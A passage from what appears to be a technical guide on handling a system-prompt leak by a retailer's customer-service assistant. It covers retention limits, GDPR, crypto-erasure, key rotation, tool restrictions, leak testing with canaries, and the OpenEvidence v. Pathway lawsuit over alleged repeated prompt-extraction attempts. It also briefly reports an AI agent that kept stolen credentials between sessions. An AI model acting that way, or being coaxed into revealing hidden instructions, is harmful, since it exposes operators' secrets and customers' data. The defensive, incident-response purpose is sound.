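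## The privacy cost of keeping full context

Graded access limits what the retailer's own reviewers can read, but it offers no protection if an intruder copies the whole archive or a court orders the retailer to hand it over. The loss of privacy then depends on how many conversations the archive contains and how much customers revealed in them.

### What a saved context contains besides the leak

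Customers who write to a shop about a late parcel often explain why it matters. One might be waiting for wound dressings, and another might need her refund today because her account is overdrawn. If the model reveals the refund limit from its system prompt in either conversation, an application that keeps the full context saves the customer's explanation along with the leak, even though the two are unrelated. The retailer could then hold health data, which European law gives extra protection, without having asked for it.

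Some of the text is about people who never used the assistant. Customers give a neighbour's name and address for a delivery, or complain about a driver by name. The neighbour and the driver don't know that the retailer has a record of them, so they are unlikely to ask the retailer to delete it.

Uploaded files can reveal even more. A photo of a broken lamp may show a child in the background, or a letter with a legible address. A bank statement sent as proof of payment lists a month of unrelated purchases. Tool results add details the customer never typed. For example, an order lookup may return past purchases that suggest the customer is pregnant or belongs to a particular religion.

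The material in a full context varies with the business. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* mentions call transcripts, complaints and account information. A coding assistant reads source code, which sometimes contains passwords. Willing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that an agent able to move through a company's systems can reach far more than a customer service transcript contains.

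### How much the retailer would hold

The text of a typical context takes up 20 kilobytes. A complete stored record is larger because it also contains metadata, the delivered text, tool results in their original format and a search index, and most storage systems keep a backup. Suppose the total is 80 kilobytes, not counting uploaded files.

| What the retailer keeps | Sessions a day | Volume a day | Sessions after two years | Volume after two years |
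|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 200,000 | 16 GB | 146 million | 11.7 TB |
| Sessions that the first detector flags | 1,019 | 82 MB | 744,000 | 60 GB |
| Cases that pass the second check | 28 | 2.2 MB | 20,440 | 1.6 GB |

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, 11.7 terabytes would cost about $234 a month, and no finance department would object to that. A better measure of the cost is the number of conversations that one break-in would expose:

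conversations exposed = conversations saved per day × days kept

A retailer that keeps every session for two years holds 146 million conversations that a breach could expose at any time. Keeping every session for only 30 days reduces that to 6 million, and keeping only the 28 filtered cases a day for 30 days reduces it to 840.

An outsider may not need much skill to get in, as Fowler's discovery of the open Sears databases showed. Employees are a less obvious risk, because anyone with permission to manage the storage could look up what a former partner wrote to customer service. In a lawsuit, the other side may demand the archive. Colleagues will also think of new uses for it. The marketing team may want to know which complaints come before a customer leaves, and whoever trains the next model will want examples from it.

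Keeping everything would preserve the one disclosure a day that the first detector misses, but it would also mean storing nearly 199,000 unrelated conversations. Once the retailer has repaired the prompt and the refund tool, that extra disclosure will usually be a tone rule or the name of a tool, which doesn't justify storing the rest for an ordinary shop. An operator whose hidden context contains other people's medical records might reasonably keep everything for a short period.

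### The GDPR and a log that nobody can change

If some of the retailer's customers live in the European Union, the saved contexts fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Four of its rules matter most here.

Purpose limitation means the retailer has to state a specific purpose before it collects the data and may not use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. "Security" is too vague, but "investigating disclosures of hidden context and correcting sessions closed by mistake" would be specific enough, and it would rule out the marketing team's project. The retailer also needs a legal basis, most plausibly its legitimate interest in protecting its service, which it has to weigh against the customer's interests.

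Data minimisation limits the retailer to the data this purpose requires. When a reviewer finds that a customer received one harmless tone rule, an excerpt is enough and the application can delete the rest of the conversation. Storage limitation requires the retailer to delete or anonymise the data once the purpose is achieved. Customers also have a right to erasure, with exceptions that include data the retailer needs for legal claims.

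A tamper-evident log seems to conflict with the duties to delete, because each hash in a hash chain depends on the records before it. The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, finalised it on 7 July 2026. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, such as the retailer's log. But the board adds that its protective measures may be useful for any blockchain that processes personal data, so the retailer has good reason to follow them.

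The EDPB says that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to justify breaking the rules, so an organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that its log does not allow deletion. It also says that the lifetime of a blockchain is not automatically a suitable retention period. It strongly discourages storing personal data as plain text on a blockchain. If an organisation must record something there, the board prefers a proof of existence, such as a keyed hash, with the data itself stored elsewhere.

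The guidelines also allow an organisation to correct some mistakes by adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one, but in other cases it has to erase the wrong data. If a reviewer wrongly records that a customer extracted the prompt on purpose, an appended correction leaves the accusation readable for as long as the log exists. The retailer should therefore keep reviewers' reasons outside the chain too, and log only a fingerprint of each one.

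Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An assistant that answers questions about parcels would not normally count as high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness would. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Because the logs are records of events, an operator could probably meet much of the requirement with metadata, without keeping whole conversations.

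### Fingerprints in the log, text elsewhere

The retailer can put the conversation in ordinary storage, where it can delete it, and give the log only a fingerprint:

*c*(*i*) = *H*(*r*(*i*), text(*i*))

Here *H* is a hash function and *r*(*i*) is a random 32-byte value that the application generates for record *i* and stores next to the text. To check the record, an investigator hashes the stored value and text together and compares the result with *c*(*i*) in the log. If the retailer deletes the value and the text, *c*(*i*) remains in the log and the chain still verifies.

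A short, predictable message can be guessed from a plain hash as easily as an account number can. The random value prevents this, because nobody can test a guess against *c*(*i*) once the retailer has deleted that value. The EDPB considers hashes without such a secret generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain.

Each record needs its own random value. If the retailer used one secret for the whole log, destroying it for one customer would make every other record impossible to check. The account identifier is a keyed hash that uses the same key in every record, so it would still link a customer's sessions after their text is deleted. It belongs in the deletable part, because the EDPB applies retention periods to identifiers as well as content.

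European regulators have not fully settled whether the remaining fingerprint is still personal data. The EDPB treats a hash as personal data while the original exists, and says that once an organisation deletes the secret, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original. In the same guidelines, it advises against recording encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain at all, because erasure requests are then hard to grant. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, criticises the board for not explaining further when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The board announced separate guidelines on anonymisation at the same time, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), and these may answer the question.

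The retailer can avoid most of this uncertainty because it owns its log. It can start a new segment every month, carry the last hash of the old segment into the new one, and delete whole segments when they expire. If one case from an old segment is still open, the retailer can keep that record with its 576-byte inclusion proof and delete the rest. A public blockchain allows none of this, so the retailer should put only the combined roots there.

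### Crypto-erasure

Write-once storage creates a harder problem, since the retailer cannot delete a locked file even when the law requires it. Crypto-erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key, without touching the file. In the retailer's case it would work as follows:

1. When the application saves a context, it generates a new key and encrypts the text, the account identifier and the random value *r*(*i*) with it.
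2. It puts the encrypted file in write-once storage and the key in a separate service that allows deletion.
3. When a reviewer opens the record, the software fetches the key, and the key service logs the request.
4. When the retention period ends, the key service destroys the key automatically and logs that it has done so.

Destroying the key makes every backup of the encrypted file unreadable at once. At 32 bytes each, 1,019 keys a day take up only about 33 kilobytes.

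The method also gives a dishonest insider a quick way to destroy evidence. An engineer who wants to erase session 88213 only has to delete 32 bytes, rather than defeat the storage lock. Any destruction ahead of schedule should therefore require approval from two people who don't work on the assistant.

Crypto-erasure fails if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key service. It also doesn't remove text that has already been decrypted, such as a reviewer's screenshot or a vendor's copy. The EDPB still considers encrypted personal data to be personal data. It warns that the text becomes readable once someone breaks the algorithm, and that even perfect encryption will eventually fail if the file is kept indefinitely. The retailer should therefore treat key destruction as a stopgap and delete the encrypted file as soon as its lock expires. If the lock lasts only as long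 as the retention period, the time between destroying the key and deleting the file will usually be short.

### Masking

Masking software replaces names, addresses and similar details before anyone stores or reads the text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes a free-to-download masking model that an operator can use on logs and chats. On a corrected version of a public test set, the model found 98.08% of personal details, and 96.79% of what it masked was personal, according to EgoistAI's blog post *OpenAI's Privacy Filter*.

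That is good performance, but how well it protects privacy depends on how much text the retailer keeps. If each context contains five personal details and the filter does as well on support chats as it did in the test, each day it would miss about three details in the 28 filtered cases, 98 in the 1,019 flagged sessions, or 19,200 if the retailer kept everything.

The filter also looks for only eight kinds of detail: people's names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. Illness isn't covered, so in the sentence "my husband starts chemotherapy on 9 December", it should mask the date but leave "chemotherapy" visible. The filter can damage evidence too, by masking a canary, which looks very much like a secret. The retailer should run the leak detectors before the masking software, show reviewers the masked copy, and keep the encrypted original only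 for as long as the case needs it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention policies

The model provider also keeps a copy of each request, under rules the retailer doesn't set. Two of the largest providers changed those rules in 2026, and for a few months they seemed to be moving in opposite directions.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request separately and then discards it cannot recognise the series.

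By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires keeping it longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* limits storage of flagged chats to two years for the text and seven years for the safety software's scores. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same limits for consumers.

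Customers disliked the new rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode existing agreements for zero data retention. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Anthropic had predicted, in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

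OpenAI instead announced on 19 August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that it would keep offering zero data retention to eligible business customers, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It gave almost the same reason as Anthropic for wanting to look across requests. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But under OpenAI's design, the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds, and automated systems examine it there. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more.

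The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not assess these promises at the time of the preview because the technical detail was not public. OpenAI's developer documentation now cites a technical white paper. In the same documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It may then store the content in encrypted logs that its staff review only if the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its software flags and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

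On 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic changed its approach and announced a similar system that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud account (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule is still the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use Claude Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

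| | Anthropic, Mythos-class models | OpenAI, business API |
|---|---|---|
| Default | At least 30 days | Up to 30 days for most uses |
| Zero retention | For eligible customers, temporarily or with storage in their own cloud | For approved customers, though OpenAI can withdraw it |
| Who can read the text by default | Approved reviewers, normally after a flag | OpenAI's staff, when enforcing its usage rules |
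| Who can read it under the new system | The customer | The customer |
| Main exceptions | Flagged content for up to two years; legal duties | Suspected child abuse images; legal duties; withdrawal for severe risks |

The two companies' policies are now closer than the August headlines suggested. Both keep data for about a month unless a customer qualifies for stricter terms, and both want automated systems to detect patterns across sessions. Pogorelec cites some evidence that such patterns exist, an Anthropic report on an attack against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case supports looking across sessions, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right retention period.

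Zero-retention agreements can also have exceptions. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged content for up to two years despite such an agreement, and it also keeps the safety software's results. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about metadata, telemetry and safety signals. A written promise also protects customers only if the provider keeps it, and Dragos found providers that ignored requests for zero retention.

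Both policies address misuse in general, such as cyberattacks and work on biological weapons. Neither provider promises to tell the retailer if its system prompt leaks, and a zero-retention agreement does not affect the retailer's own logs. The default retention period matters to the retailer only because a key it deletes from the prompt today may stay in the provider's records for another month, or for two years if the provider flags the conversation.

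Storage in the customer's own cloud could even increase what the retailer holds. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains that customers still have to store the data so that Anthropic's software can monitor it. A 30-day window would contain 6 million of the retailer's sessions, or 480 gigabytes. The team that investigates leaks would soon notice that a full archive was available, but using it for leak investigations would be a new purpose, which the retailer would have to justify under the GDPR before anyone opened any of it.

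### When a court overrides a deletion promise

In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted unsaved chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, asked the court to stop the deletions because they wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Within days, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted and temporary chats, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

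Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, dates the order to 13 May 2025. OpenAI objected on 3 June (OpenAI, 2025), and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. OpenAI argued that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Stein replied, in effect, that users had agreed to the retention because OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

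TechRound reports that OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, under an order that Wang signed on 9 October. Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case* adds that the publishers could still examine the chats already saved, and that OpenAI still had to preserve chats from accounts or domains that the Times named.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She held that OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" failed to protect users, Law360 reports. OpenAI had offered to search the logs and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers. Wang refused that offer, and Stein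 upheld her decision and rejected the privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

On 9 March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on the publishers' request to penalise the company.

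The users whose chats OpenAI kept had no part in the lawsuit, and some had deliberately chosen a temporary chat. Removing names leaves the rest of a user's story in the logs, as with the chemotherapy patient, and a unique story can identify the person who told it. The judges may still be right to trust anonymisation against casual readers, particularly as court orders restrict who sees the logs.

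A retailer is less likely to face such a demand, but if a court imposed an equally broad order on it for the same 136 days, it would end up with 27 million sessions, or 2.2 terabytes, that it had never intended to keep. A short retention period would not prevent this, because it limits only what exists when the order arrives. The retailer should ask at once for a narrower order, such as one limited to sessions with a disclosure, and store the preserved text separately so that nobody uses it for anything else. It should also stop destroying the keys of the records concerned, because a court would treat crypto-erasure as deletion. Its privacy notice should promise deletion "unless the law requires us to keep the data", because the retailer may not be able to keep an unconditional promise.

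### A retention schedule for the retailer

The schedule covers records kept for leak investigations. If the retailer also keeps chat transcripts so staff can help returning customers, that is a separate purpose with its own retention period.

| Record | New records | Default period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context of sessions without an alert | 200,000 a day, briefly | Until the slower checks finish, and at most one hour after the session | The application needs the text in case a check raises an alert |
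| Full context of alerts that the second check discards | 991 a day | 14 days | Reviewers read a sample of 20 a day within one week |
| Reviewed cases: false alerts and harmless disclosures | Most of the 28 a day | 30 days after the case closes | The customer may appeal, or the pattern may recur |
| Incidents at level 3 or 4 | Few, once the prompt is repaired | 90 days after the case closes | Staff may have to check the repair or answer a complaint |
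| Cases that end in action against an account | Few | Six months after the case closes | The flag on the account lasts as long |
| Metadata without text | 200,000 a day | 90 days | Outside reports can arrive late |
| Log entries with fingerprints | 200,000 a day | 12 months, in monthly segments | They show whether the other records are intact |
| System prompt versions, without keys | One for each change | As long as the assistant is in use | They contain no customer data |

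Under this schedule, the retailer would hold the text of about 8,300 recent sessions and 13,900 discarded alerts at any time. Even if it kept all 28 cases from each day for six months, they would add 5,100. The total of 27,300 is less than one five-thousandth of the 146 million conversations in a two-year archive.

Staff can extend a retention period by placing a hold, which must be in writing. The entry should name the case, the records, the reason, the person who decided and a date within 90 days for reviewing the decision. A customer's complaint, a regulator's question or a court order is a valid reason, but the chance that the records might be useful is not. Once the reason no longer exists, staff release the hold and the ordinary period applies again.

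The retailer closes the case on session 88213 on 20 December 2026, so the record is due for deletion on 20 March 2027. On 10 January the customer asks the retailer to erase her data. She has made no claim, the engineers have corrected the prompt, and nobody suspects her of anything, so the retailer has no good reason to refuse. The storage lock still prevents the file from being deleted, so two people approve destroying its key early. Destroying the key makes what she wrote about her lamp unreadable, and the application deletes the file in March. The retailer can keep a short finding with no customer data in it: an answer given under version 47 of the prompt disclosed the refund limit on 1 December, and 104 tokens of that answer reached the screen.

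## Repairing the system and closing the incident

The retailer ended session 88213 two seconds after the first alert, but that repaired nothing. The old key still worked, other customers' chats still used version 47 of the prompt, and only a switch kept the refund tool from paying any amount the model entered. CoSAI advises responders to fix the underlying weakness as well as the symptom. For the retailer, that means six repairs, with the most urgent first:

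| Repair | When | How to tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the key and check who has used it | Within the hour | The service refuses the old key |
| Enforce the refund limit in software | Before the refund tool goes back on | The software rejects a refund one cent over the limit |
| Narrow what the tools can do | In the same week | A lookup of another customer's order fails |
| Rewrite the prompt | After the repairs above | Staff would not mind seeing it on a public forum |
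| Replace the canary | With the new prompt | The detector finds the new string in a test answer |
| Test the new version | Before any customer uses it | The old version leaks in the test and the new one does not |

### The key

Replacing a key means issuing a new one and disabling the old one. Many services accept both for a while so that programs can switch over without interruption, so issuing a new key doesn't by itself lock out anyone who has the old one. The engineer should keep the new key out of the prompt and then disable the old one.

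The next task is to find out whether a stranger has used the old key. The check has to go back to when someone outside the retailer could first have read the key, which may be long before the alert. Suppose the key was added to the prompt on 3 August 2026. The provider has received it ever since, and any disclosure that the detectors missed could have revealed it, so the check must cover 120 days. If the service keeps only 90 days of usage records, nobody can check the first 30 days. Investigators should record this gap in the case file instead of concluding that nobody misused the key.

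Staff can look for calls that came from unfamiliar network addresses or asked for data that the assistant never requests. They can also compare the service's call count with the retailer's own log. If the service's count is higher, someone else may have made the extra calls.

### Limits and tools

SecureFlag recommends handling security checks in separate software that always applies the same rule and that auditors can examine. For refunds, checking each request on its own may not be enough. If the limit is $50, a customer who bought a $120 lamp could get the full price back by persuading the model to issue three $40 refunds. The software should therefore add earlier refunds on the order to each new request before checking the limit. It should also take the account number from the customer's login, because the model could enter someone else's.

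The refund tool will be safer still if the model enters only the item and the reason, and the software calculates the amount. The order lookup could return only the delivery status, not past purchases. SecureFlag also advises operators to expose only the tools each task needs and to keep hints about user roles out of the tool descriptions. But if the application chooses tools by task and misjudges what a customer wants, the assistant won't be able to help, so the retailer should start by restricting what each tool accepts and returns.

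### Why a new prompt is not enough

Adding a sentence that tells the model not to reveal its instructions is the easiest change after a leak, but it does nothing about the copies people already have, the old key or the refund tool. The new text can also leak the same way, since protective wording helped only modestly in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

Rewording the prompt can still reduce accidental leaks. In session 88213 the model quoted its rules to justify refusing a refund, so the new prompt should give it something public to quote, such as the returns policy, and let it offer a human agent. Once software enforces the refund limit, the prompt no longer needs to include the figure. The refund tool can return a message that the request needs staff approval. Renaming the tools would achieve little, because the new names could leak just as easily.

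The old canary is now weaker evidence of another leak, because someone who finds the leaked prompt online may paste it into a chat, and the assistant may repeat the canary without revealing anything new. The retailer should add a new canary but keep searching for the old one, since finding it shows that the leaked copy is circulating.

Testing requires many runs because the model's answers vary. Suppose the assistant refused 400 refunds in the two days after version 47 went live, and the ten leaks all occurred in those sessions, a rate of 2.5%. In 300 simulated refusals, version 47 should leak seven or eight times. If it never leaks, the test does not reproduce the fault, so a clean result for the new version would not show that the fault is fixed.

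If the new version does not leak in 300 runs, its true rate is probably below 1%. At 200 refusals a day, that could still mean two leaks a day. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit falls to 0.1%, or one leak every five days. The retailer also needs to test the new version on ordinary questions, in case the new wording makes the assistant refuse too much.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual. Giving the new prompt to 5% of sessions first would quickly reveal whether the assistant had stopped offering refunds, but it would be a poor test for leaks. Version 47 caused about five leaks a day across all sessions, so a similar fault would cause only about one every four days in a 5% sample.

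### Who has to be told

The retailer should immediately notify the key's issuer, which can disable the key and search its own records. It should contact the model provider the same day if the provider's records contain a live secret or if the model seems to be at fault, and include the request identifiers. It should apologize to customers whose chats it closed by mistake when a reviewer finds the error. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the legal team is accountable for messages to outsiders and the communications team handles them.

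A leaked system prompt alone is usually not a personal data breach. The GDPR defines such a breach as a security failure that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, and the retailer's prompt contains no personal data. A prompt that lists employees' names and phone numbers would be different. In session 88213, the customer saw details only of her own order.

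Suppose the order lookup had returned a stranger's order and the assistant had included his name and address in its answer. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the retailer would have to notify its data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If a reviewer confirmed the breach at 16:00 on Friday 4 December, the notice would be due by 16:00 on Monday 7 December.

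The retailer does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but it still has to document the breach. If the risk to the stranger is high, for example because the order reveals an illness, the retailer must also tell him. A leaked key can lead to the same duties if the usage records show that an intruder used it to read customer data.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing the rule by extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing the duty to notify on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. Governments were still negotiating it in May, when a compromise text appeared in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Parliament's committees followed with a draft report in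 June, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The retailer should still plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make little difference for most companies, because the first notice can only be general and a detailed report follows later. Keeping a half-completed form in the playbook would probably save more time. Bright Defense reports that the EDPB adopted a common template in June 2026 and opened it for consultation.

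Other laws may apply. CoSAI points out that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, and that health, finance and critical infrastructure have further rules. It advises operators to consult a lawyer.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

An operator that suspects deliberate extraction may also consider suing. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, calls the case perhaps the state's most closely watched trade-secret suit of the year.

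OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with the professional identification number of someone in Florida and then, on or around 9 November 2024, made dozens of attempts to extract the system prompt. It also alleged trade-secret theft, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition.

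US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see its prompt, that its terms of use prohibited extraction, and that it had trained the model to resist extraction. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether information can still be a trade secret if a model freely gives it out. An operator that has publicly described its prompt as not confidential would find it even harder to show that the prompt is a trade secret.

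Session records supported only part of OpenEvidence's claim. The company had sent Pathway a sample log of Mullie's messages, and its complaint quoted several of them but none of the chatbot's replies. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) pointed out this omission. Pathway said that the exchange was a single 15-minute chat and that the answers were variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." It argued that trying to obtain a secret is not misappropriation, which requires someone to acquire, disclose or use the secret.

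OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained the prompt, a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet show. It also suggested that Pathway might have used other, disguised accounts. The filings therefore contain good evidence that Pathway tried to get the prompt, but none that the prompt was disclosed. If the replies had contained the prompt, OpenEvidence could have filed them under seal, out of public view. If they were all refusals, as Pathway maintained, OpenEvidence should have known from its own records that its trade-secret claim was weak.

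Pathway also argued that the terms of use were not a binding contract because unregistered visitors never had to accept them. It disputed whether the cost of investigating and blocking its accounts, which OpenEvidence put at well over $5,000, counted as damage under the computer-fraud law. An operator that may want to sue should therefore record which version of the terms each user accepted and how many hours staff spent on the response.

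The court never resolved these arguments. Doximity, another company that OpenEvidence was suing, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case that October and planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), and then the Doximity suit (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 20 October 2026). No US court appears to have decided whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

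The retailer has no reason to sue anyone over tone rules and a refund limit. An operator with a valuable prompt should save both sides of the conversation and read the answers before sending a legal threat.

### Rehearsing with a planted canary

CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and hands-on drills that measure response times. For a leak drill, the retailer can set up a test copy of the assistant with a new canary and a dummy key. The test prompt instructs the model to repeat certain passages when asked an agreed question, so nobody needs to attack it. Some planted answers should copy the canary, while others should paraphrase one rule without it. The drill should also include harmless chats that quote the returns policy. The organiser lists these sessions in advance but doesn't tell the staff on duty when the drill will start.

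The same figures are worth collecting in drills and real incidents:

| Figure | Calculation | Session 88213 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | From the first hidden token in the output to the alert | Under 2.4 seconds |
| Time to copy | From the alert to a checked copy | 1 second |
| Time to closure | From the alert to the refusal of the old session identifier | 2 seconds |
| Share of the prompt delivered | Prompt tokens the customer received, divided by all tokens in the prompt | About 60 of 1,200, or 5% |
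| Wrongly ended sessions | Harmless sessions closed, divided by all harmless sessions | Not applicable |
| Records that verify | Complete records that pass the hash check, divided by all sessions on the organiser's list | 1 of 1 |

The last calculation uses the organiser's list so that sessions missing from the log count as failures. If 20 planted sessions produce 19 records and all 19 verify, the result is 95%, not 100%.

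The share of the prompt delivered can be misleading, since the whole API key makes up only 2% of it, so the retailer should also note which lines got out. It should report the slowest time as well as the median, because paraphrased leaks have to wait for the slower checks.

Small drills give only rough results. If the detectors catch 19 of 20 planted leaks, their true detection rate could be as low as about 75%. Drills are even less useful for measuring how often the system wrongly ends sessions. The live system wrongly ends about ten a day, or one in 20,000, so a drill with 100 harmless chats would probably show none. Reviewers' decisions and successful appeals give a better estimate.

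At least one drill should take place at night to test whether the engineer answers the phone. The engineer should also replace the dummy key and show that the service rejects the old one.

### From first alert to closure

The log for session 88213 covers 19 days. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December, 14:32:10 | The key search finds a match; the application stops the stream and freezes the session | Done |
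| 14:32:11 | The application checks the saved copy | Complete |
| 14:32:12 | The application closes the session and tries the old identifier | Refused, as it should be |
| 14:34 | Staff switch off the refund tool and call the engineer | Done |
| 14:55 | A reviewer compares the delivered text with version 47 | Level 3: the refund limit and 13 of the key's 40 characters reached the customer |
| 15:10 | The engineer issues a new key and releases version 48, which contains no key | Logged as "key replaced" |
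| 15:14 | The engineer tries the old key | **Failed: the service accepts it** |
| 15:21 | The engineer disables the old key and tries it again | Refused |
| 16:40 | Staff finish checking 90 days of key use | No unexplained calls; 30 earlier days unchecked |
| 17:30 | The reviewer finds nine related sessions | No other person's data in any of them; the legal team records why it is not notifying the regulator |
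| 3 December | The refund software starts enforcing the limit | It rejects a test refund one cent over; staff switch the tool back on |
| 7 December | Staff test version 49, which has a new canary | No leaks in 3,000 runs; version 47 leaks 8 times in 300 |
| 8–9 December | Version 49 goes to 5% of sessions, then to all | No similar leak |
| 17 December | Staff review the response | They change one step in the playbook |
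| 20 December | Staff verify the record, close the case and release the storage hold | The 90-day retention period begins |

The failure at 15:14 happened because the service accepts two keys at once and the engineer had not yet disabled the old one. The 15:10 entry looked like a success, and only the test call showed that the old key still worked. Without that test, the retailer might not have learned of the mistake until months later, when a stranger used the key.

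The engineer leaves the 15:10 entry in place and adds a correction stating that the old key worked until 15:21. The usage check must now also cover those 11 minutes, and one of the calls made during that time is the engineer's own test. On 17 December, staff change the playbook step from "replace the key" to "replace the key and confirm that the service refuses the old one".
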